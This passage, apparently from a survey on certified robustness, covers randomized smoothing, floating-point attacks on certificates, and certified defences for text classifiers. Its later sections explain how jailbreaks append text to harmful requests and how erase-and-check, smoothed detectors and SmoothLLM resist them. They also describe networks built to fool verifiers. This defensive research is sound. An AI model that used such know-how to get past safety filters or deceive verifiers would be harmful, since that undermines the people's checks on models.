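This is the earlier formula for a linear classifier, Φ(−r/s), solved for the radius. If the base classifier is linear, smoothing leaves its decisions unchanged and the certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary. For any other classifier, the formula gives the radius that a linear classifier with the same vote share would have.

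The result is also a Lipschitz certificate. Cohen and colleagues point out that, for any base classifier, Φ⁻¹(p) as a function of the input has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/s. Dividing Φ⁻¹(p) by 1/s gives R again.

With more than two classes, the radius is (s/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A is the top class's share of the votes and p_B the runner-up's. Programs usually simplify this by counting all the other votes as votes for a single class, which can make the radius much smaller when the losing votes are scattered. If A gets 60% and no other class gets more than 10%, the full formula gives 0.38 at s = 0.5 and the simplified one gives 0.13.

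Cohen and colleagues also proved that R is the largest radius that can be certified from these vote shares alone. For any perturbation longer than R, some base classifier has exactly these vote shares at the original input, but a different class wins the vote at the perturbed input. Certifying a larger radius therefore requires more information about the base classifier.

### From a sample of votes to a radius

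Nobody can compute the exact share p for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies and select the most common class.
2. Draw 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many receive that class.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound for the class's true share, chosen so that it exceeds the true share with probability at most α.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius s·Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

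The fresh copies are necessary because a class may come top in a sample partly by chance, so reusing the same votes would bias the bound upwards. If the class picked from the small sample is wrong, the bound almost always falls below one half and the program abstains.

If s = 0.5, α = 0.001 and 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the standard (Clopper-Pearson) lower bound on the true share is about 0.9890, and the radius is 0.5 × 2.290, or about 1.145. If we knew that the true share was exactly 99%, the radius would be 1.163, so sampling reduces the radius by less than 2% here.

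The cost is much higher when the vote is unanimous. A sample can't prove that the true share is 100%, since a few dissenting votes may simply not have turned up. With n unanimous votes the lower bound is α^(1/n), which for 100,000 votes is 0.99993. The radius is then about 1.906, even if the base classifier gives the same answer everywhere and no perturbation of any size could change the vote. More samples raise this cap very slowly:

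| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Largest certified radius at s = 0.5, α = 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.17 |

A radius of 2.5 would take about 24 million copies. The cheaper way to certify large radii is to increase the noise, since the cap is proportional to s, but more noise makes images harder to classify. Voráček and Hein measured certified accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images, using 110-layer networks that other researchers had trained for each noise scale:

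| Noise scale s | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 88.0% | 77.8% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 83.6% | 74.6% | 60.2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 70.6% | 61.8% | 50.2% | 33.8% | 17.4% | 0 |
| 1 | 51.6% | 44.8% | 37.8% | 27.8% | 18.2% | 11.0% |

The zeros come from the cap on the radius. At s = 0.25, for instance, no image can get a radius above 0.95, however robust the vote is.

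### What the certificate covers

The certificate applies only to the vote, so someone who certifies a smoothed classifier and then deploys the base classifier alone has no guarantee. A tiny change may still flip the base classifier's prediction. The base classifier may even disagree with the vote on the clean image, because that image is a single point and has no weight among the noisy copies.

In practice, the vote is also estimated from a sample of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues' prediction program abstains when the top two classes are too close to separate reliably. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 noisy copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make the program abstain often by pushing the vote close to a tie while staying inside the certified radius. The certificate guarantees only that the winner of the ideal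 vote will not change, which is not enough for a system that must always give an answer.

The error rate α comes from the sampling. At α = 0.001, certifying 10,000 images produces at most about ten wrong certificates on average. A correct certificate covers every perturbation inside its radius, so α = 0.001 does not mean that 0.1% of perturbations get through. Reducing α to one in a million lowers the cap on the radius only slightly, from 1.91 to 1.82 for 100,000 copies.

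The bigger drawback is the amount of computation. In 2019, certifying one image on a graphics card took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet. Prediction needs far fewer noisy copies of the image. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image, but it still required 100 runs of the network. Compressing the base classifier reduces the computation in each run, but it also changes the classifier whose votes were counted.

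### Results on ImageNet

Ordinary networks classify noisy images poorly because they were not trained on any, so Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifier, a 50-layer residual network, on images with Gaussian noise. The first column below shows their results. For scale, a perturbation of length 1 can change one pixel value across its whole range, or 1,000 pixel values by 8/255 each.

| Radius | Noise-trained network, 2019 | Best other method up to 2022 | Diffusion denoiser, 2022 | Denoiser and adapted classifier, 2025 |
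|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 57.0% | 71.1% | 74% |
| 1 | 37% | 44.6% | 54.3% | 64% |
| 2 | 19% | 30.4% | 29.5% | 40% |
| 3 | 12% | 23.4% | 13.1% | 29% |

The later improvement comes from cleaning the noisy copies before classifying them, which Salman and colleagues proposed in 2020. They put a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier and treated the pair as the base classifier. The certificate remains valid because the proof holds for any base classifier. With their own denoisers, they certified only 33% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5.

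Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove Gaussian noise. Their program finds the step in the diffusion model's schedule where the noise level matches s, rescales the noisy copy accordingly, denoises it in one pass and classifies the result. Diffusion models normally generate images in many small steps, but a single pass was faster and gave better accuracy. Carlini and colleagues argue that the first pass already has access to all the available information about the original image, and that each further step adds fresh noise that can only destroy some of it. For their ImageNet result, they used existing models without further training.

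They claim to beat all earlier methods up to radius 2, although one earlier method does slightly better in their results at 1.5 and 2. Sample size also matters at the largest radius. They drew 10,000 copies per ImageNet image, while Cohen and colleagues drew 100,000. At s = 1, an image can be certified at radius 3 with at most three dissenting votes in 10,000, but with about 100 in 100,000.

It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the denoiser, because Carlini and colleagues also used much stronger classifiers trained on extra data. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) certify 45.2% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5, using a 110-layer residual network behind the diffusion denoiser. Carlini and colleagues reported 63.0% with a large vision transformer, and the noise-trained network of 2019 had reached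 43.0% with no denoiser. Much of the improvement at small radii therefore seems to come from the classifier. The denoiser lets people use a strong classifier without retraining it on noise.

A single pass of denoising returns the clean image plus s times the error in the denoiser's estimate of the noise, so the classifier sees slightly distorted images, and the distortion grows with s. Hedayatnia and colleagues adapt the classifier to these images. They start from random noise, change it by gradient ascent to make the denoised image harder to classify, and train the classifier on the result. On ImageNet at radius 0.5, the same classifier certified 62% without adaptation, 68% after training on ordinary denoised images and 74% with their method. They tested only 100 images, so the 74% has a standard error of more than four points. The rise from 62% is good evidence that adaptation helps, but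 the three-point lead over Carlini and colleagues, who tested 1,000 images with a different classifier, is little evidence that the method is better.

Other recent work keeps the denoiser but changes how the noise is used. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) analyse a full sequence of denoising steps that adapts to the input, and report gains in both certified and clean accuracy on ImageNet. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) varies the noise scale between inputs and still builds its base classifiers with diffusion denoising.

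Smoothing still certifies many more images than Lipschitz networks at these radii. At radius 1 on ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues certify 54.3% of images, against 22.4% for LipNeXt. However, LipNeXt needs only one run per image, and its certificates have no sampling error.

### When the attacker can change every pixel

All these radii are Euclidean lengths. Many attacks are instead limited in how much they can change any single coordinate, and smoothing gives weaker guarantees against them as the number of coordinates d grows. If all d coordinates change by e, the perturbation has length e√d, so a Euclidean radius R covers per-coordinate changes only up to R/√d.

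√d is about 55 for CIFAR-10 and about 388 for ImageNet images at the usual 224 by 224 pixels. The radius of 1.145 from the worked example therefore covers changes of up to 5.3/255 per coordinate on CIFAR-10, but only 0.75/255 on ImageNet. Covering 8/255 on ImageNet would take a Euclidean radius of 12.2. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, that radius requires noise of scale 3.2 on pixel values that run from 0 to 1, which would make the images unrecognisable.

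Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions might suit other kinds of perturbation. In 2020, papers by Blum, Yang and Kumar, each with colleagues, made this look unlikely for per-coordinate changes. Blum and colleagues proved that if a noise distribution certifies a fixed per-coordinate change for every base classifier, its scale in almost every pixel must grow in proportion to √d. Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal review these results in *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) and stress that the limit applies to proofs that use only the vote shares.

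That leaves two ways around it. One is to collect more information. Kumari and colleagues describe a method that also measures the vote under a second noise distribution, which can yield Euclidean radii that grow with √d but needs more computation. The other relies on image resolution, because, as Cohen and colleagues observe, higher-resolution images can tolerate more noise. If an image has twice the width and height but no new detail, averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise, so s can double. Since √d also doubles, the per-coordinate guarantee stays the same.

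Despite this limit, smoothing is competitive on small images when the change to each coordinate is small. Carlini and colleagues certify 65.5% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5, with 91.2% clean accuracy, after fine-tuning their classifier. Those certificates cover changes of up to 2.3/255 per coordinate. The convolutional network verified with α,β-CROWN has about the same certified accuracy at 2/255 and lower clean accuracy, though the smoothed classifier used extra training data. Covering changes of 8/255 requires a radius of 1.74. The smoothed classifier's certified accuracy has already dropped to 35.5% at radius 1, about the same as the verified network achieves for the full 8/255, so bounding the network is clearly the better choice there.

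Gaussian noise also makes no sense for words, so smoothing for text uses random deletions or substitutions instead.

### Certificates that rounding errors break

The proofs behind both kinds of certificate assume exact arithmetic. Computers store most real numbers only approximately and round after each operation, and researchers have used these tiny errors to find prediction flips inside certified radii.

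Even the exact formula for a linear classifier's radius, |score|/‖w‖, can fail when computed in floating-point arithmetic. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) moved an input straight towards the decision boundary by the computed radius, then searched many neighbouring floating-point numbers for one that flipped the output. This worked for more than half of their random linear classifiers. It also worked on up to 15% of the inputs they tried on a neural network for handwritten digits, with certificates from a bound-propagation verifier. In these tests, the attacker could measure the perturbation's length with ordinary rounded arithmetic. When Jin and colleagues required a guaranteed upper limit on the true length to fall within the radius, the success rates were lower but still above zero.

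Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius doesn't solve this, because the error depends on the number of features and operations. In some cases, Jin and colleagues could still attack a radius reduced by 0.1. They instead compute the radius with interval arithmetic, which tracks a lower and an upper limit for each number and always rounds outwards. The lower limit of the resulting interval is then a safe radius.

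A verifier has a further problem because the deployed network rounds too. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard note that different software and hardware produce different errors for the same network. They show that someone who can alter a network's weights or architecture can make the verifier CROWN certify something false. They suggest modelling the rounding of both the verifier and the deployed program, or using quantized networks that avoid floating-point numbers.

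Modelling the deployed program is difficult. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order and precision of operations in the environment where they run, and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. This included interval methods that correctly account for their own rounding, because these methods bound the output that exact arithmetic would give. Szász and colleagues argue that bounding the deployed program's output as well is much harder. They designed their networks to fool verifiers, so the result matters most when a network's supplier has a reason to cheat.

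Floating-point rounding can make a smoothing certificate wrong by a large margin. Voráček and Hein give an example with one coordinate. Let a = 210/255, and let the base classifier return 1 if subtracting a from its input and adding a back gives exactly the same floating-point number. This always holds in exact arithmetic. In floating-point arithmetic, it holds for virtually every number computed by adding noise to a, but for only about 46% of those computed by adding noise to 0. With s = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, the standard procedure certifies class 1 within a radius of 1.9 around a, but the vote at 0, only 0.82 away, goes to the other class.

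The proof of the smoothing certificate relies on the overlap between the noisy copies of two nearby inputs. In floating-point arithmetic, the last few digits of a noisy number can reveal its value before the noise was added. One coordinate reveals little, but the thousands in an image can together identify the original almost with certainty. Voráček and Hein used this to construct a classifier for a two-class version of CIFAR-10 that gets 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 test images, even though a perturbation of size 1 or less can change its prediction on every one of them. They warn that a company could use the same method to pass an official robustness test on images it knew in advance.

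The repair applies to inputs that take a fixed set of values, such as images. It rounds every noisy pixel to a grid and draws the rounded values directly using random integers, so the program never adds floating-point noise to the input. The smoothing theorem then applies to a base classifier that begins with this rounding step. In the one-coordinate example, the repaired procedure certifies a radius of 0.6, which correctly excludes the flip at 0.82.

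If the program reuses the same noise for all images, the repaired procedure takes 9.87 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 9.82 without the repair. Errors on different images are then no longer independent, but each certificate keeps its stated error rate. With fresh noise for every image, the time rises to 31.7 seconds. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks in the table above, the repair changed certified accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. Voráček and Hein found no sign that rounding had distorted these networks' results, but only the repaired procedure can rule that out.

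## Certificates for text and language models

The smallest possible change to a text inserts, deletes or replaces one character or word, whereas an image can change by an arbitrarily small amount. Certificates for text therefore usually use edit distance, the smallest number of these edits needed to turn one text into another. A certificate with radius 3 covers every text within three edits of the original.

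The number of word edits is a poor measure of how much a text's meaning has changed. Adding "not" to "worth seeing" takes one edit, and a good classifier ought to change its answer. A certificate that covers this edit guarantees that the answer will stay the same. An ordinary paraphrase can take many edits. "The film was too long and the ending made no sense" and "The movie dragged on and I couldn't follow the ending" make much the same complaint, but they are nine word edits apart.

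The free text that language models write is also hard to certify because two answers can differ in every word and be equally good, so a changed output is not necessarily a failure. Most certificates for text therefore apply to text classifiers, such as spam detectors or filters that screen prompts before a language model answers them.

### Smoothing by deleting words

In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) adapt randomized smoothing to text. They delete each word independently with a fixed probability p, instead of adding Gaussian noise, and take a vote over the classifier's predictions on many such copies. The base classifier is RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model, which they fine-tuned on texts with words missing.

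Random deletion also protects against substitutions, because it sometimes removes every word the attacker changed. Suppose he replaces r words. With probability pʳ the program deletes all of them, and the remaining words are then distributed as if he had changed nothing. In every other case, the worst has to be assumed about the vote. The top label's share can therefore fall by at most 1 − pʳ, and the runner-up's can rise by at most the same amount. The top label stays ahead if its original lead, as a share of the votes, is more than 2(1 − pʳ). Solving for r and rounding down gives the certified radius:

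r = ⌊log_p(1 − lead/2)⌋.

Huang and colleagues prove that this radius covers any mixture of insertions, deletions and substitutions. If p = 0.9 and the top two labels get 95% and 5% of the votes, the lead is 0.9 and the radius is five edits. Even with a unanimous vote, the radius is at most three edits at p = 0.8, six at p = 0.9 and thirteen at p = 0.95.

They used 1,000 copies of each text to choose the label and 4,000 to compute the radius, with 95% confidence. The table shows their results next to the cap implied by the formula.

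| Task | Average words | Deletion rate | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with smoothing | Median radius | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG-News) | 38 | 80% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 | 3 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 231 | 90% | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 | 6 |
| Spam (Spam-assassin) | 228 | 90% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 | 6 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 90% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 | 6 |
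| Unreliable news (SatNews) | 385 | 95% | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 | 13 |

Spam detection still works well from the about 23 words that survive in a typical e-mail, and at least half the e-mails reach the cap. Film reviews do worse, and Huang and colleagues suggest this is because sentiment depends more on single words such as "not". The median certificate for a 231-word review covers two edits, so rewording one sentence, as in the example above, far exceeds it.

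Earlier certificates for text often covered only substitutions, so a single inserted word voided them. Covering every kind of edit makes the perturbation set enormous. A radius of 8 on SatNews covers at least 10⁵⁴ texts, though nearly all of them are gibberish.

In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) increase the deletion rate for longer texts, which can usually lose more words and still be recognisable. They report that the median number of texts a certificate covers rises by up to 30 orders of magnitude. In the *CERT-ED* results, each additional edit multiplies this number by a few million, so 30 orders of magnitude would amount to only four or five more edits.

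The method also needs thousands of runs per text. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) tests substitutes that take less compute than its baseline of about 2,000 runs, but their guarantees limit the error rate across inputs and prove nothing about a particular text.

### Checking every erased version of a prompt

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets around this training. Many jailbreaks add text to a request that the model would otherwise refuse. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, exploit the fact that the original request is still there. Their procedure, erase-and-check, works with any filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe:

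1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again, then erase the last two, and so on up to d tokens.
3. Label the prompt harmful if the filter flags any of these versions.

If an attacker appends at most d tokens, one of the erased versions is the original request, so if the filter flags the original, the procedure must also flag the altered prompt. This guarantee holds for any filter and for any attack that only adds up to d tokens in the permitted places. The certified share is therefore the share of unaltered harmful requests that the filter detects. On AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, this was 92% of 520 requests when Kumar and colleagues used the language model Llama 2 as the filter. With DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they fine-tuned for the task, it was 100% of 120 requests.

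The same argument covers tokens added elsewhere if the procedure erases every set of tokens that the attacker might have added. Requests in AdvBench average about 16 tokens. Adding 20 makes 36, and checking such a prompt takes the following number of filter runs:

| Where the attacker can add up to 20 tokens | Filter runs |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | about 530 |
| Scattered anywhere | about 55 billion |

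For scattered tokens, Kumar and colleagues therefore tested only small numbers. With DistilBERT, erasing up to six tokens took 28 seconds per prompt.

The guarantee can cover an addition longer than the request because one flagged version is enough to flag the whole prompt. Kumar and colleagues show that if the procedure required a majority of versions to be flagged, as in smoothing, it could not certify more than d/2 added tokens. But flagging on a single version also gives the filter more chances to raise a false alarm. In tests with up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the procedure passed 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT, though these rates are measured, not guaranteed. They matter because a filter that flagged every prompt would have a certified share of 100%.

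The guarantee does not cover rewording, because replacing or deleting even one word of the original request takes the prompt outside the perturbation set. It also does not stop someone from altering a safe prompt so that the filter flags it, an attack Kumar and colleagues consider unlikely.

### Smoothing a safety detector

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, certify safety detectors against substitutions. One of their methods masks each token with probability β and averages the detector's score, from 0 for safe to 1 for harmful, over the masked copies. If the average on the original prompt is p, then after d substitutions it is at least

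p − (1 − βᵈ).

The reasoning is the same as for deleted words, since all d changed tokens disappear with probability βᵈ. The detector flags the prompt as long as the average stays above a threshold.

This threshold largely determines the result. With β = 0.1, even a perfect average of 1 guarantees an average of only 0.1 after one substitution and 0.01 after two. Chen and colleagues therefore set the threshold at 0.000046. With a yes-or-no detector, this means flagging a prompt when about one masked copy in 22,000 looks harmful, which is close to the rule in erase-and-check. Masking can then certify at most four substitutions. When they raised the threshold to 0.1, the average radius fell to zero in all six configurations they tested.

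They drew a million copies for each of 50 harmful prompts from AdvBench. They chose the threshold by testing harmless prompts, but warn that this does not give an independent estimate of the false-alarm rate. The best average radius was 2.02 tokens, for a detector built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that replaced tokens at random instead of masking them. Detectors built on smaller models averaged between 1.00 and 1.92.

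Two tokens is a small radius, but a much larger one would not necessarily be better. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand that someone could replace an average of 2.12 tokens in a prompt before its harmful meaning might disappear. A certificate with a larger radius can require the detector to flag prompts that are no longer harmful. The number of edits doesn't determine whether a prompt is still harmful, since a paraphrase may keep the harmful meaning while replacing many more tokens than the certificate covers.

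Longer prompts leave more room for improvement. When Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times, the estimated limit rose to 14.60 tokens, but the best certified radius for a detector built on Llama 3 was 6.84.

### Certificates in embedding space

A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. Embeddings can change by small amounts, so the interval methods used for images apply to them directly. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) uses these methods to certify a small classifier of toxic comments. The perturbation set contains every change that moves each coordinate of each token's embedding by at most δ.

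The classifier reads one token at a time and updates a list of eight numbers, its state:

new state = A × (old state) + B × (embedding).

Interval propagation computes a range for each number in the state, starting from the first token. At each step, the matrix A multiplies the width of the widest range by at most the norm of A, which here is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. The new embedding then adds a fixed amount of width. If the norm is below 1, the width levels off, however long the text. Thapliyal adds a penalty during training that pushes the norm below 1. The certificate needs only one pass through the text and has no sampling error.

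| δ | Certified share with the penalty | Certified share without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 59.2% | 41.0% |
| 0.0005 | 36.9% | 9.7% |
| 0.001 | 25.7% | 0.3% |

These are shares of the correctly classified comments in a test set of 600. The norm was 0.999 with the penalty and 1.091 without it.

The computed ranges are not exact in general, although Thapliyal describes them as exact because the classifier is linear. Interval propagation misses cancellations between the numbers in the state, just as it did in the small ReLU network. The final score is a weighted sum of all the embedding coordinates, so its exact worst-case change is δ times the sum of the absolute weights. This change can stay bounded even when the norm of A exceeds 1. The certificates are still valid, but some of the advantage from the penalty may come from the bound rather than the classifier.

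The bigger problem is that these changes are smaller than real edits. Thapliyal compared them with distances between word embeddings and found that δ = 0.0001 is well below the average distance produced by a typo, while δ = 0.001 reaches only the closest pairs of synonyms. The comparison is informal because the proof does not connect embeddings to edits. If the certified ball contains no other token's embedding, the certificate covers only the original text. In *AdaptDel*, Huang and colleagues make the same criticism of smoothing in embedding space, whose certificates typically cover no edits.

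The proof also doesn't cover the larger jailbreak detector in Thapliyal's paper, which an attacker can still defeat by substituting tokens. A logistic regression on each prompt's average embedding detected jailbreaks at least as well. The regression is linear, so the sum of its absolute weights gives an exact certificate, although Thapliyal states that it cannot be certified.

### Guarantees about what a model writes

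A certified filter limits which prompts reach a language model, but it guarantees nothing about the model's answers to the prompts that pass. Free text must be turned into a label before it can be certified. Chen and colleagues describe two ways to do this. One certifies that the answer does not begin with a particular word, which helps only against attacks that depend on that word. The other adds a judge that marks each answer as safe or unsafe, and certifies the probability of a safe answer, so the guarantee is only as reliable as the judge's labels.

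They expect the second approach to be difficult in practice, and the masking formula shows why. A filter can use a tiny threshold, but a model whose answers are safe only 0.005% of the time would be unacceptable. Even if every answer to the masked prompts is safe, guaranteeing 90% safe answers after one substitution requires β to be at least 0.9, so the model would have to answer prompts with nine tenths of their tokens masked.

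Robey and colleagues avoid this problem in *SmoothLLM* (2023) by making an assumption about the attack. Their defence makes N copies of the prompt, randomly changes a share of the characters in each and runs the model on all of them. A judge marks each response as jailbroken or not, and the defence returns a response that agrees with the majority. If each copy independently resists the attack with probability α, the binomial distribution gives the probability that the majority resists.

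The hard part is finding a lower bound for α. *SmoothLLM* assumes that the attacker's added text is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack always fails once k or more of its characters change. The bound is then the probability that the random changes hit at least k of those characters. If the attack can still succeed after such changes, the guarantee does not hold.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. The success rate of attacks fell as more characters were changed but did not reach zero. They therefore assume that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε after k or more changes, and estimate ε from data. For one type of attack on Llama 2, their fitted curve gives ε = 0.05 at k = 6. They conclude that ten copies are typically enough for a 95% chance of resisting the attack.

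In their example, 24 of a prompt's 240 characters change, and 100 of the 240 belong to the attack. Their formula then gives α of at least 0.93, and ten copies resist with probability above 99.99%. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because the fitted success rate is an average over many attacks. If one attack in twenty survived almost any change and the rest always failed, the average would still be about 5%, but more copies would not stop the attack that survives. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker does not adapt to the defence, and they caution that their fitted curves may not apply to other models or attacks.

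Chen and colleagues certify the same kind of random character changes without assumptions about the attack, but only for a safety detector and with their very low threshold. The average radius ranged from 2.25 to 3.84 characters, fewer than many words contain.

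## Estimating how often the output changes

The simplest way to estimate how often perturbations flip a model's output on a given input is to draw N perturbations independently from the chosen distribution and run the model on each perturbed input. If k of them flip the output, k/N estimates the flip probability. This method needs only the model's outputs, so it works for networks of any size or design.

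### Counting flips

The number of flips in N independent draws follows a binomial distribution, so the Clopper-Pearson method gives an exact interval for the flip probability. Randomized smoothing also uses the lower end of a Clopper-Pearson interval to certify votes. After k flips, the upper end of the 95% interval is the flip probability at which k or fewer flips would occur 2.5% of the time, and the lower end is the probability at which k or more would. For example, ten flips in 10,000 draws give an estimate of 0.1% and an interval from 0.048% to 0.184%.

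If no flips turn up, only an upper limit is of interest. With flip probability p, the chance that 3,000 draws all leave the output unchanged is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.1%,

so a tester can be 95% confident that the flip probability is below 0.1%. In general the limit is about 3/N.

Setting an upper limit of one in a billion on the probability of a flip therefore takes about three billion draws without a flip. Estimating a probability of that size with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 100 flips, which would require about 100 billion draws. Webb and colleagues needed about an hour for five million draws on an image classifier with two million parameters. At that speed, three billion draws would take 25 days and 100 billion would take more than two years for a single input.

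A better formula can't get around this. A network with a flip probability of 0.1% has a 5% chance of producing no flips in 3,000 draws. In that case, if the draws that don't flip contain no information about the ones that do, its results will look the same as those of a network that never flips. A tighter limit from 3,000 draws requires something more, such as knowledge of the network's weights, a better choice of where to draw, or an assumption about how rare events behave.

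The exact interval also assumes that the tester fixed N in advance. Suppose a tester wants to show that the flip probability is below 0.1%, and passes the network if 3,000 draws produce no flips. Otherwise, the tester continues to 4,700 draws and allows one flip, then if necessary to 6,300 and allows two. Each test has a 5% error rate on its own, but in sequence they pass a network whose flip probability is exactly 0.1% about 9% of the time. PRoA, a method by Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend (2022), uses an inequality that holds at every sample size at once, so the tester can stop at any time, but the interval is wider. Even before that adjustment, Hoeffding's inequality, the usual starting point for such methods, gives an upper limit of 2.2% for 3,000 draws without a flip, compared with 0.1% from the exact interval.

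### Multi-level splitting

Webb and colleagues estimate rare flip probabilities with multi-level splitting, a technique from 1951 for simulating the transmission of particles. It uses the score s(x′) defined earlier, which rises to zero when the output flips. Instead of waiting for a flip, the program measures how often the score gets part of the way there:

1. Draw N perturbed inputs from the distribution and compute their scores.
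2. Set a level that the highest tenth of the scores reach.
3. Discard the inputs below the level, and copy the survivors at random until there are N inputs again.
4. Move each copy by M small random steps, rejecting any step that takes the score below the level. A standard rule (Metropolis-Hastings) accepts or rejects the remaining steps, so that the copies come to resemble fresh draws that happen to lie above the level.
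5. Compute the new scores and repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero. The product of the shares that passed each level is the estimate.

For a linear classifier, an input with radius 1 under Gaussian noise of scale 1/6 has a flip probability of Φ(−6), or about one in a billion. A tenth of all draws move the input more than 1.28 noise scales towards the boundary, and a tenth of those move it more than 2.33. Repeating this gives further levels at 3.09, 3.72, 4.26, 4.75, 5.20, 5.61 and 6.00. The ninth level is the boundary, so multiplying the nine factors of one tenth gives the flip probability, about 10⁻⁹.

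With N = 10,000 and M = 1,000, this takes about 90 million runs of the network. If the copies were fully independent, the standard error would be about 9%. Plain sampling would need about 120 billion runs for the same accuracy.

Webb and colleagues used these settings on a small network that predicts from six numbers whether two vehicles will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of the 500 properties supplied with the network could be violated and 328 could not. Splitting found a violation of each of the 172, typically in about three seconds. Plain sampling with ten billion draws took about three minutes and missed violations of eight of these properties. Both methods correctly returned zero for the other 328.

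If no flip exists, the level approaches zero but never reaches it, so the program stops once its running estimate falls below a chosen threshold and reports zero. This zero does not prove that no flip exists, but a positive estimate always comes with an actual input that flips. The share of inputs that are truly robust therefore lies between the share with certificates and the share with an estimate of zero.

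Webb and colleagues used both certification and splitting to measure robustness on 50 handwritten digits while training a network to resist changes of up to 0.1 per coordinate. The certification method ran out of memory for larger changes, so they could measure those only by splitting. They found that the training also improved robustness to changes of up to 0.2, but that robustness to changes of up to 0.3 began to decline after about 20 passes through the data.

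Splitting's main weakness is that its samples depend on each other. Copies of one survivor start at the same point, and if they take too few steps, they stay close together and bias the estimate. Images with more coordinates need more steps. Repeating the run doesn't reveal the bias, because every run with too few steps has it. Splitting also relies on the score rising gradually towards a flip. If the only flips lie in a small region surrounded by inputs with large margins, the survivors will probably gather somewhere else.

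### Using the network's bounds

A verifier can rule out flips in part of the perturbation set, so sampling there is unnecessary. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019) propose an algorithm of this kind in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, though their property concerns pairs of inputs instead of flips. A pair of inputs drawn from the real world and at most δ apart violates the property if the outputs are more than k times as far apart as the inputs. A network is probabilistically robust if at most a fraction ε of such pairs violate the property.

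Their program places two copies of the network side by side. It then uses abstract interpretation, a general form of bound propagation, to work backwards from a violation to a region that contains every violating pair and some harmless ones. The program samples only inside this region and multiplies the violation rate it finds there by the region's probability. For example, if the region has a probability of one in a million and one in a thousand pairs inside it violate the property, the overall probability of a violation is one in a billion. About 100,000 samples from the region would contain 100 violations, enough for a relative standard error of 10%.

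This is importance sampling, which draws from a distribution q that makes the rare event common and multiplies each result by p/q to correct for not sampling from the original distribution p. Mangal and colleagues report no experiments because they were still implementing the algorithm. Its efficiency depends on the region being small, and the loose bounds typical of large networks could make the region include nearly all inputs. The algorithm also compares its estimate with ε without allowing for sampling error.

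PROVEN, published by Weng and colleagues in 2019, bounds the probability of a flip without sampling. It takes the linear bounds that a verifier such as CROWN computes and calculates how often a random perturbation would push them past zero. For the small ReLU network from the discussion of verifiers, at the input (0, 0) with e = 0.4, linear relaxation could not rule out a flip because its upper bound on the score, x₁ − 0.2, can be positive. But a flip would require x₁ to be at least 0.2. If x₁ is uniformly distributed between −0.4 and 0.4, that happens a quarter of the time, so the flip probability is at most 25%. This bound is proven and has no sampling error, but it is loose, since the true flip probability is zero.

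The method gains more when there are many independent coordinates, because their random changes mostly cancel. If a linear bound gives equal weight to all 3,072 coordinates of a small colour image, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the shift from random changes exceeds one thirteenth of the worst-case shift with probability at most 1 in 10,000. The certifiable noise grows less than thirteenfold, because the linear bounds must hold over the whole range of the noise and loosen as that range grows.

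CC-Cert, by Pautov and colleagues (2022), is meant for changes such as rotation and blur, for which linear bounds are harder to get. Let Z be the largest change in any class's probability. A flip requires Z to be at least half the margin in probabilities, by the same algebra as for logits. Call this threshold a. For any positive t, the Chernoff-Cramér bound states that

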